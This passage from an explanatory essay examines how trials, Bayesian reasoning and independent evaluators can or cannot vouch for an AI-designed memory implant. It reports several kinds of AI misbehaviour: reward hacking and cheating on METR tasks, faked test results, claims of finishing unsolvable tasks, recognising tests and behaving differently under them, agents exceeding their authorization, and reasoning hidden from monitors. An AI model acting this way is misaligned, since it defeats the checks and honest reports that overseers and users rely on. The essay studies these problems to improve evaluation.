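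Treating more patients for four weeks would not have revealed this harm. If six hundred people each use the memory implant for a month, they accumulate 50 years of use, but the trial shows nothing about the second month. The harm also continued after the trial stopped, because the drug had already done its damage. An implant that changes the brain gradually could also cause harm that continues after a trial stops.

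Trials can also miss rare harms. If the setting seriously injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 users has a 74% chance of including no such injuries. If a million people later use it, about a hundred will be injured. Surveillance after approval is meant to find these cases, but it depends on somebody connecting the injury with the device. A doctor would probably report a seizure that begins at the electrodes, but probably nobody would report a divorce, even if the implant had made divorce slightly more common.

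Some harms appear only when many people have the upgrade. Suppose the memory implant makes people a little too confident in plans with many steps. If one engineer on a team of ten has it, the other nine will probably notice the mistakes, but if all ten have it, they may approve each other's bad plans. Participants in a small trial live among people without the implant, so the trial would look safer than widespread use. A faulty software update would also affect every user on the same day, including the surgeons needed to treat the others. The rule of three does not account for such shared failures because it assumes that each person's outcome is independent. Similarly, a trial of three hundred people during the same mild summer would not show how the implant behaves in a heat wave, and Thompson's evolved circuit shows that a few degrees can matter.

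### An AI system that designs stimulation

An AI system has already designed electrical stimulation for one person's brain, in a study that let researchers check its predictions as the study progressed. *Deep learning refines how bionic eyes communicate with the brain* (Herrick, 2026) describes the participant, a 27-year-old man in Spain who had lost his sight after a head injury. Surgeons had placed 96 electrodes in his visual cortex for a planned six months. When the electrodes delivered current, he saw spots or shapes of light, called phosphenes.

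The electrodes could record as well as stimulate. Pehuén Moure, Jacob Granley, Fabrizio Grani and their colleagues used the recordings to train a neural network to predict how the man's cortex would respond to a given pattern of stimulation, taking into account what the cortex had been doing just before. They then chose a response they wanted and used AI to find stimulation that should produce it, either with a second network that gave an answer at once or with a slower, more precise search.

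In the *Neuron* paper *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex*, both methods came closer to the intended responses than conventional methods did, and used less current. The man's perceptions were also more consistent. He reported whether he saw a phosphene and sometimes described its shape, size, brightness and color. The recorded brain activity predicted these reports substantially better than the stimulation settings did.

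The researchers could therefore catch a mistake by checking whether the cortex responded as the network had predicted, and then whether the man saw what that response suggested he would. Neither check required anyone to understand the network. The designer of the memory implant could likewise commit to a prediction of the brain's response before anyone switches on the setting. If the recording doesn't match the prediction, the doctors can stop, even if the patient feels fine and has remembered eight words.

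This comparison is limited because the study involved only one man and a phosphene is much simpler than a thought. The researchers also chose the target responses themselves. But nobody knows what brain activity should look like in a person holding eight items in mind, so the AI designing the memory implant would have to choose both the target and how to reach it. It could then accurately predict a response that is bad for the user.

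Animal trials can help at an earlier stage, but their usefulness is limited. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used an artificial network that models the visual brain to choose where to stimulate, then tested the network's predictions in living primates. Researchers could observe what the animals did, but an animal cannot describe the color of a phosphene or say that it feels less like itself.

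Stimulation can also have effects that nobody was looking for. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) reports improved visual function after stimulation of the human visual cortex. Unexpected effects could also be harmful, and researchers who measure only the effect they predicted could miss them.

### An AI-designed drug

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further through the stages. The disease gradually scars the lungs and often kills. Insilico Medicine used AI tools to identify a protein, TNIK, as a target and to generate a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to having a drug ready for formal safety studies. After animal studies, the company tested the drug on 78 healthy people in a phase 1 trial.

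The next trial, a phase 2a, enrolled 71 patients for 12 weeks. They received a placebo or one of three dosing schedules, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the results, with lung function measured as forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

| Group | Patients | Patients with serious adverse events | Average change in lung function (95% range) |
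|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 3 | −20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 2 | |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 4 | |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 7 | +98.4 ml (10.9 to 185.9) |

The result for the highest dose is encouraging because untreated patients normally lose lung function. But a fair test compares the groups, as in the memory-training study of schoolchildren. The groups differed by about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from the published ranges gives an interval of −11 to 249 ml, so chance could explain the difference.

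The safety results are uncertain too. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo. If the drug made no difference, a split at least this unfavorable to it would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The investigators concluded that the drug was safe and well tolerated, but the trial seems too small to tell. They also said that longer and larger trials were needed.

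Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a larger, phase 3 trial lasting 52 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the company plans to enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China and compare how fast their lung function declines. If half of them receive the drug and none has a particular serious reaction, the risk of that reaction could still be as high as about 1.9%, by the rule of three. AI shortened the design work, but not the time needed to observe the drug's effects over a year. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of this phase, under favorable conditions.

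The trials so far do not suggest that an AI design deserves an easier test. AJMC notes that AI-discovered drugs have generally failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs, and that none had completed phase 3 when the rentosertib results appeared in 2025.

Rentosertib is also easier to judge than the memory implant would be. Chemists know the molecule's structure and which protein it blocks, and every patient on a given dose receives the same treatment. The blind man's stimulation, by contrast, was fitted to his own brain and to its state at that moment. If the memory implant works this way, each of the 300 participants will have different settings. Their results will then be evidence about the designer's method of choosing settings, which may not suit a new user's brain. If the designer changes its method after the trial, the old results may no longer apply.

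### A plan for the memory implant

A cautious plan would use a fixed version of the design method throughout and allow no changes between stages without new tests.

| Stage | Who takes part | What stops it | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animals, at least a year | Recordings, human brain tissue removed in surgery, animals | Overheating, seizures, tissue damage, too much current | Whether people gain anything; any effect that only a human brain would show |
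| First humans, minutes at a time | One patient, then others one by one, up to about ten | Any serious reaction, or a brain response outside the designer's prediction | Any harm below about 26%, and anything slow |
| Dose-finding, six months | About 30 patients | Two serious reactions at the same strength, or loss of sleep or judgment | Harms below about 10%; whether gains are due to expectation |
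| Controlled comparison, two years | 600 volunteers, half with a dummy setting | More serious harm with the real setting, or families reporting a changed person | Harms below about 1%; later harms; effects of widespread use |
| Limited release, five years | 3,000 users, then a pause before more | A pattern of injuries that the control group did not have | Harms below about 0.1%; effects over a lifetime |

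The percentages assume that no participant suffers the harm in question.

The first participants could be people with epilepsy who already have electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. If the electrodes are in suitable places, these patients would need no extra surgery. Doctors would start with a weak version of the setting and leave it on for a few minutes. They would also need to justify how long they wait before starting the next patient. A day would have been enough to reveal the reaction to TGN1412, but thirteen weeks would barely have been enough for the reaction to fialuridine. Waiting three months after each of ten people would take more than two years, so doctors might compromise by waiting three months after each of the first two and a week after each of the rest.

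Healthy people would not join until the controlled comparison. All 600 would need the operation, including the 300 with the dummy setting, who would take the risks of surgery for no benefit until the trial ended. An ethics committee might well refuse to approve this. Researchers could instead compare implanted volunteers with people who have no implant, but then everyone would know who had the implant, and researchers could not separate the effects of the setting from those of the surgery or the volunteers' expectations.

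The trial would also need the families' help. Cognitive tests would cover the promised ability and some of the drawbacks, but a spouse is more likely to notice that someone has stopped caring about their friends. The researchers should ask families in both groups the same questions, without telling them which setting the person has. These checks would not reliably catch a hidden flaw that stays inactive during the trial. Going back to their old memory at the end may not be safe for everyone, so the researchers should keep monitoring people who switch the setting off.

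The five stages would take about nine years even without pauses between them, and the controlled comparison alone would need about six times as many people as had received an implanted brain-computer interface in clinical trials worldwide by October 2026. During those years the designer would probably offer better settings, each as untested as the original had been. An individual can reduce their risk by letting others go first and accepting an older setting. But a trial still needs a first participant, who will have only the animal results and the designer's predictions to rely on.

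## Upgrades fitted to the tests

A clean trial of the memory implant is a guide to later use only if the implant keeps behaving as it did during the trial. The rule of three assumes that it will. This assumption is usually reasonable for a drug, because a molecule does not change when a trial ends, but it is less reasonable for a device whose designer knew, or could find out, what the tests would measure.

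### What a clean trial does to the odds

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose the user thinks there is a 5% chance that the implant has a serious flaw, and 300 people then use it in a trial without coming to harm. Let f be the chance of a flaw before the trial, and c the chance that a flawed implant would get through the trial without harming anyone. If a sound implant is certain to get through, the chance of a flaw afterwards is

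f × c / (f × c + 1 − f)

If the flaw would harm 1% of users during the trial, c is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The probability of the flaw after the trial is then 0.05 × 0.049 / (0.05 × 0.049 + 0.95), or about 0.26%, nearly twenty times lower than the 5% before it.

If the flaw harms nobody until the trial is over, c is 1, and the formula gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95), which is still 5%. The trial would be clean with or without the flaw, so the user learns nothing from the result.

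A real user would not know which kind of flaw to expect. Suppose they split their 5% into 4% for a flaw that harms one user in a hundred from the start and 1% for a flaw that appears only later. After 300 clean cases, the probability of the early flaw falls to about 0.2%, while that of the late flaw stays at about 1%, for a total of 1.2%. Recruiting 3,000 people instead of 300 would lower the total only to about 1%, almost all of it from the late flaw.

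A lot depends on how likely a late flaw is, which depends on how it could have got into the design. The designer may have picked the best scorer from many candidates, without anyone intending the flaw. Developers may have rewarded the designer for passing tests. Or the designer may be deceiving people.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose the designer generates 1,000 settings and keeps the one with the highest score on a word test. Most scores follow a bell curve centered on five items, with a standard deviation of one item. Ten flawed settings add two items to the score by making the user worse at noticing anything else, which no test measures. Only 1% of the settings are flawed, but the winner will be flawed about two times in three. If the designer had tried only ten settings, each with the same 1% chance of being flawed, the winner would be flawed about 7% of the time.

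A longer search therefore raises both the score and the risk that something undesirable produced it. Repeating the word test with new words would correct for luck, which usually contributes to the best score among many settings. It would not expose the flaw, because the flawed settings really do raise the score.

Thompson's circuit came to depend on the temperature of the room in much this way. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes a medical example. Researchers trained software to find pneumonia in chest scans, and it unintentionally learned to pick out scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans, but testing it on more scans from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

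### Rewarding the designer for passing

Training an AI designer on test scores makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, whereas picking the highest-scoring upgrade leaves the designer unchanged. If a shortcut earned the score, training reinforces the shortcut, a problem AI researchers call reward hacking.

It can make a test result almost impossible to interpret. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, on a set of software tasks. It wanted to know how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, the model could complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts:

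| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but its staff had at least detected some cheating. If nobody had looked for it, the model would have received the most favorable figure.

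Telling a system not to cheat may not help much. Rogero reproduces METR's 2025 results, in which models reward hacked in 80% of attempts under the original instructions. The rate was the same when the instructions also asked them not to cheat, and rose to 95% when the instructions asked them to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. It fell to 70% when the instructions appealed to the needs of Alzheimer's researchers. Those models are now old, but METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the problem persists.

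The problem can survive an attempt to fix it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a programming assistant that edits its own code, some versions of which faked test results. The researchers ran the system again to produce versions that did not report using tools they had never used, and scored each version out of 2 on how well it avoided this. One version made some real progress and reached 1.67, but another scored highly without solving the problem.

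### The mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch

Developers often have to rely on people's opinion of an AI system's work because they have no way to measure it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, consider what this means for the plan to have AI systems do the research that would make more powerful AI systems safe. They assume that the systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

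The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in systematic ways, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a system's behavior in the real world. A system trained on people's approval of its work learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they miss. Some may also be unlike any a human researcher would make, so reviewers will not think to look for them.

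Suppose a batch of designs contains 90 mistakes of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 10 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. The designer removes the mistakes they catch.

| Rounds of review | Easily noticed mistakes left | Rarely noticed mistakes left | Share the next review would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 82% |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 18% |

The designs have improved from 100 mistakes to 9. But the reviewers have become much worse at finding the remaining mistakes, and a clean review means less after the second round than it did at the start. A reviewer who remembers catching four mistakes out of five will be too confident.

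Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that science usually recovers from bad judgment. Physicists believed for decades that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to give up the idea. They argue that AI safety may not get the chance to recover, because the first serious mistake could put a dangerous system into use.

This point applies only partly to cognitive upgrades. Doctors can try the memory implant on one person and stop if it goes badly, so even a terrible result would be limited to that person. Much of the work also has a clear standard of success, such as whether a person can repeat eight words. The designer can learn from seizures, poor sleep and failed word tests about as well as a drug company can.

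The argument applies almost fully to slow harms and to changes in values. Developers may discover these errors only after many people have had the implant for years, and correcting the design then would not restore those people. Judging whether someone's values have changed is also the kind of task Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. If developers rewarded the designer whenever families reported no change in a user, it might eventually produce implants that change people in ways their families do not notice.

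This argument applies when developers reward the AI designer for reviewers' approval. A designer trained only on measurements, such as recordings of sleep, would fit its designs to those measurements instead of to the reviewers' blind spots. That is still a problem, but people can deal with it by measuring more things.

### Systems that can recognize a test

To get a flaw past the tests on purpose, a designer needs some idea of what the tests are. Current AI systems often have some idea of this when they are the ones being tested.

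In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families did best in its family. Earlier work cited in the paper found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from saying it suspected a test 20% of the time to 80% during its training.

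What a system writes is not a reliable guide to whether it has recognized a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. In all six, a simple readout of internal activity separated test questions from real users' messages better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test questions contained no sign that it was aware of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did contain one. Test questions also differ from users' messages in style and topic, so the readout may have partly detected those differences rather than recognition of a test.

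A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily cheat on it. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognize tests, by asking them directly. OpenAI says that reasoning about oversight does no harm in itself but is a precondition for getting around some safeguards. Recognition alone can still trouble evaluators. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

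These experiments tested AI systems, whereas the memory implant would be a product of one. An implant with a fixed setting cannot recognize that it is being tested. But researchers usually publish trial plans in advance, so the AI that designed the implant might know roughly how long the trial will last and what it will measure, and might not need to recognize a test either.

An improvement in behavior can also be ambiguous. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior reassuring in one way, because it was fairly open and OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, and OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorization. OpenAI reported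 that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship model, in none.

Astra may have scored zero because it is better behaved, which would be the ordinary explanation. A model that had learned to behave well only in tests would also score zero, so the score does little to distinguish between these explanations, just as 300 clean cases do nothing to rule out a flaw that appears only later. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

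### How likely deception is

Most AI systems show no sign of such intent on most tasks, and a user who assumed the worst about every designer would turn down many good designs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company judged its most capable generally available model, Claude Fable 5, to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties, though Anthropic was assessing its own products. According to Rogero, outside researchers who examined records of real programming sessions found many exaggerated claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring, but severe cases appeared in just under 2% of sessions. He also reports that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more.

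This reply seems right but limited, and it is stronger for a narrow system trained only on brain recordings than for a general one trained on text about clinical trials. It justifies a lower probability of deception before the trial, but the trial itself still adds no evidence either way. A user who starts with a probability of one in a thousand will end with the same probability. The user may reasonably accept that, since even a clean trial of 300 people can't rule out an ordinary risk of up to 1%. A regulator has more reason to worry about the same one in a thousand, because a concealed flaw could harm a million users at once.

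The reply is weaker against reward hacking, which needs no hostile intent and is more common on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on programming tasks that had no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of them, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Nobody knows whether any setting can double a healthy person's memory. If none can, finding one is also an impossible task, and a designer that is not rewarded for admitting this has a reason to produce something that only passes the tests. Developers could reward it for saying that it has found no such setting.

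### Which remedies help

| Remedy | Selection by score | Reward for passing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests unknown to the designer | Helps a great deal | Helps while the results stay out of training | Helps if the designer cannot predict what they cover |
| Simpler designs | Helps, by leaving fewer candidates to choose from | Helps somewhat | Helps, by leaving less room for a hidden routine |
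| Longer observation | Helps with slow harms | Helps with slow harms | Helps only if the flaw shows itself in that time |

In its second run in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the programming assistant gamed the scoring more often when it could see the scoring code, which is some evidence for keeping tests secret. Outside researchers could choose some of the memory implant's tests after the designer has committed to a setting, just as the random columns in Freivalds' test are chosen after the answer is submitted.

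A secret test becomes less reliable with use. If the user rejects a setting because it fails the test and asks for another, this selects for settings that pass, even if the designer never sees a question. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) criticizes self-improving systems that keep one fixed test for a similar reason, and proposes letting the evaluators change along with the designs. Its method accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against evidence that does not depend on the evaluators. For the implant, that evidence might be accident records or sleep recordings, but nobody has anything comparable for values.

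Punishing whatever a check finds creates a related danger. Rogero reports that when developers use monitors of a model's written reasoning in its training, the model can learn to obscure the reasoning and keep cheating. METR credits OpenAI for not doing this. Developers of an upgrade could likewise reserve some checks for deciding whether to stop, and never train the AI designer on the results.

Simplicity helps most when it lets people test everything. If an implant had only eight on-off switches, it would have 256 settings, and researchers could test every one on recordings. But small designs can still be hard to understand, as Thompson's hundred cells showed, and the simplest settings may not give anyone a memory for eight items. The user may have to accept a smaller gain, perhaps six items, to get a device that engineers can examine more fully.

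Longer observation lowers the estimated chance of a flaw only slowly. Suppose that chance starts at 5%, and that any flaw would reveal itself at some point in the next ten years, with every moment equally likely. Two clean years would lower the chance to about 4%, and five clean years to about 2.6%. If the flaw depends on a situation that has not yet come up, waiting helps only if that situation arises in ordinary life. Researchers can improve on this a little by continuing the trial's measurements on a random sample of later users, without announcing an end date. They would also have to keep the implant's design fixed during that time, as in the trial.

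## Independent evaluators, human and artificial

A user who cannot judge the memory implant can ask someone who might be able to, such as a neurologist, a regulator or another AI system. But evaluators sometimes disagree. Suppose one neurologist, Dr. Adams, calls the new setting safe and another, Dr. Brown, calls it dangerous. The user can't learn enough neurology in a month to settle the matter, so they have to decide which doctor to believe.

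### Choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a layperson can have good reasons for believing one expert over another or can only trust one blindly. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past results.

Only a neurologist can check most of what the two doctors say, but the user can still notice whether each doctor answers the other's points. If Dr. Brown answers each of Dr. Adams's points and Dr. Adams answers none of Dr. Brown's, then Dr. Brown probably knows more about the subject. Goldman considers this clue legitimate but not conclusive, and he warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. The clue is even weaker when the experts are AI systems, which can produce an answer to almost anything, accurate or not.

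The user might also count how many experts take each side. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this helps. How far Dr. Adams's approval should move the user depends on a ratio:

P(Adams approves, if the setting is safe) / P(Adams approves, if it is unsafe)

If Dr. Adams approves 90% of safe settings and 30% of unsafe ones, the ratio is 3. A user who began with even odds should now think the setting 75% likely to be safe. Suppose a third neurologist, Dr. Clark, then approves it too. The user should multiply the odds by a second ratio:

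P(Clark approves, if Adams approves and the setting is safe) / P(Clark approves, if Adams approves and it is unsafe)

If Dr. Clark ran separate, equally good tests that do not share Dr. Adams's errors, this ratio is also 3, and the probability rises to 90%. But if Dr. Clark goes along with Dr. Adams 80% of the time whether or not the setting is safe, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.8, or 1, and the probability stays at 75%, even with a thousand colleagues like Dr. Clark. Goldman compares such colleagues to the followers of a guru, though the example shows that a follower who often disagrees can be just as uninformative.

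Dr. Clark could add evidence by running an experiment, or by going through Dr. Adams's reasons and being ready to reject them. The user therefore needs to know how each expert reached their opinion, which is often easier to find out than whether the opinion is right.

A credential is also a form of agreement, since it means established experts approved of someone's training. It is only as reliable as their judgment. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their credentials. Nobody has yet had the chance to become an established expert on AI-designed memory settings. Dr. Adams's certificate shows an ability to recognize a seizure, but not to predict which settings will cause one.

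Goldman thinks an expert's past results may be the best evidence. He argues that laypeople can use them even when they couldn't have answered the same questions themselves, because many questions become easy later. In 2001 hardly anyone could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anybody in the city will be able to see whether there is one.

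Suppose Dr. Brown reviewed 20 earlier settings before anyone used them and predicted that three would cause seizures. If exactly those three later did, a random guess would have had a 1 in 1,140 chance of picking them. The user can verify this record without knowing any neurology. The record is strong evidence about seizures but weak evidence about changes in values, because it is hard to check afterwards whose values changed. An evaluator who missed a concealed flaw would be credited with a success until the flaw appeared. If the evaluator is an AI system, its developer may also have replaced the version that earned the record.

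*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and would give up on the problem as Goldman poses it. It agrees with him that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves. Goldman's conclusion is mixed. He admits that people can only occasionally find out the track records of the experts they are judging, but points out that a few experts with proven records can train others and vouch for them. For the memory implant, somebody would have to start building such records years before the user needs them.

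### Why the seller should not pay the judge

Bias is often easier for a layperson to discover than incompetence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs, which would explain part of the difference without bias, but a reader who sees only the conclusions can't tell how much.

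Economists call a product a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) give the example of car repair. A driver can tell afterwards that the car runs, but not whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment. The mechanic may do too little, do too much, or do a small job and charge for a large one.

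*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) explains that some economists use the term "credence good" for products whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. For example, a buyer can't tell by tasting tuna whether the crew that caught it harmed dolphins. The memory implant is a credence good in both senses. Its designer tells the user what they need, and after ten years of use they may still not know whether it contains anything hidden. The user can, however, test the promised ability with a list of words.

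Doctors and their families seem to have fewer major operations than other people. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. They also cite an estimate that a 10% increase in surgeons per person leads to about 3% more operations.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition keeps sellers honest if buyers are all alike, if diagnosis and treatment are so closely linked that a buyer in effect commits to both, and if buyers can either verify which treatment they received or hold the seller liable for an inadequate one. The market for memory implants would probably fail the first and third conditions. Users' brains differ, and a user who could not verify what the setting does would have to rely on liability. A designer could offer a refund to anyone who can't remember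 eight items, but a court would struggle to decide whether the implant had made someone care less about their friends.

A common remedy is to separate the person who recommends a product from the person who profits from it. Many countries do this by having doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacists sell them. For the memory implant, the designer would not decide who needs the new setting, nor choose or pay the people who judge whether it is safe.

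### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this kind of separation on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, an audit often cost less than measuring the pollution would have, which suggests that some auditors hadn't measured it.

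The experiment included 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which covered the cost of measurement and left a modest profit.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
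- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the repeat measurements showed them to be.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest made the largest reductions.

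The researchers introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. They found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

A regulator could copy the arrangement for the memory implant by assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a fund that all designers pay into. The repeat measurements are harder to copy because no instrument measures someone's values or counts the hidden routines in a device. Two evaluators can repeat a word test or a sleep recording, just as two technicians can measure the same chimney a week or two apart and expect similar readings.

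Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist Rahman that could partly fill this gap. Under it, an employer would secretly change something at random and see whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could similarly plant known flaws in simulated settings and mix these settings with the real ones it sends for evaluation. If an evaluator caught all 30 planted flaws, the rule of three would put its miss rate for such flaws below about 10%. The regulator would also have to count false alarms, or an evaluator could get a perfect score by reporting flaws in every setting. The test covers only the kinds of flaw that the regulator can invent, and an AI designer may produce others.

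### Why more evaluators may not help

Even honest evaluators with no stake in the result can all miss the same flaw. Suppose each evaluator misses 10% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, three evaluators will all miss only 0.1% of serious flaws. But if half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared blind spot, they will all miss the same 5% of serious flaws, however many evaluators there are.

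| Number of evaluators | Flaws that all miss, if independent | Flaws that all miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.00% |

The second evaluator is useful, the third adds very little, and the other seven add almost nothing. A weaker evaluator with different blind spots would help much more. If it misses 30% of flaws, and is no more likely than usual to miss the ones the first three miss, adding it reduces the share of flaws that every evaluator misses from 5% to 1.5%.

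Evaluators can share a blind spot without talking to each other. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the plan of having several programmers write the same program and using the majority answer. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a version, and according to the engineer Ganssle, every version went through a million automated tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. At the 99% confidence level, Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the versions fail independently.

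The programmers worked separately, at two universities, so copying probably doesn't explain why their programs failed together. A more plausible explanation is that some parts of a problem are difficult for almost everybody. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would probably do little to prevent such joint failures. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. The experiment shows that keeping evaluators apart is not enough to make their errors independent, but it used only one programming problem, so it can't show how often independence fails in general.

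### Shared mistakes among AI systems

AI evaluators are cheap, so a user could easily consult ten of them. Developers already use panels of language models to judge other models' work. A standard formula estimates how much a panel is worth if it has n members and the average correlation between their errors is r:

effective number of evaluators = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation r is 0 if the members' errors are unrelated and 1 if the members always err together. As the number of members n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

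In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the one most people in a group of 100 had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right about 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected under independence. People disagreed about many of these pairs too, so some of the supposed errors may have been reasonable readings. But differences in difficulty, as Kohli measured them, explained only a small part of the panel's poor performance.

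Kohli's models are now fairly old. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models correctly picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small, freely available models, each with two sets of instructions. These made many more errors but shared fewer of them.

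The pattern extends to predictions about the world. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of about 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. The formula turns these correlations into effective numbers:

| Panel | Members | Average correlation of errors | Effective number | Most that any number of similar members could reach |
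|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.206 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Kohli, models from seven families | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three models | 3 | 0.771 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Typical human forecasters | 3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 | 3.3 to 10 |

A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. The three leading models got 93.3% right by majority vote, far more than the small models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. One likely reason is that good models no longer make the easy mistakes. The user should therefore want accurate evaluators, but not treat their agreement as much stronger evidence than a single opinion.

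Adding a different kind of evaluator helps with some tasks. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with the five small ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's votes were slightly less accurate than those of the three leading models alone on one set of questions (91.5% against 93.3%) but more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

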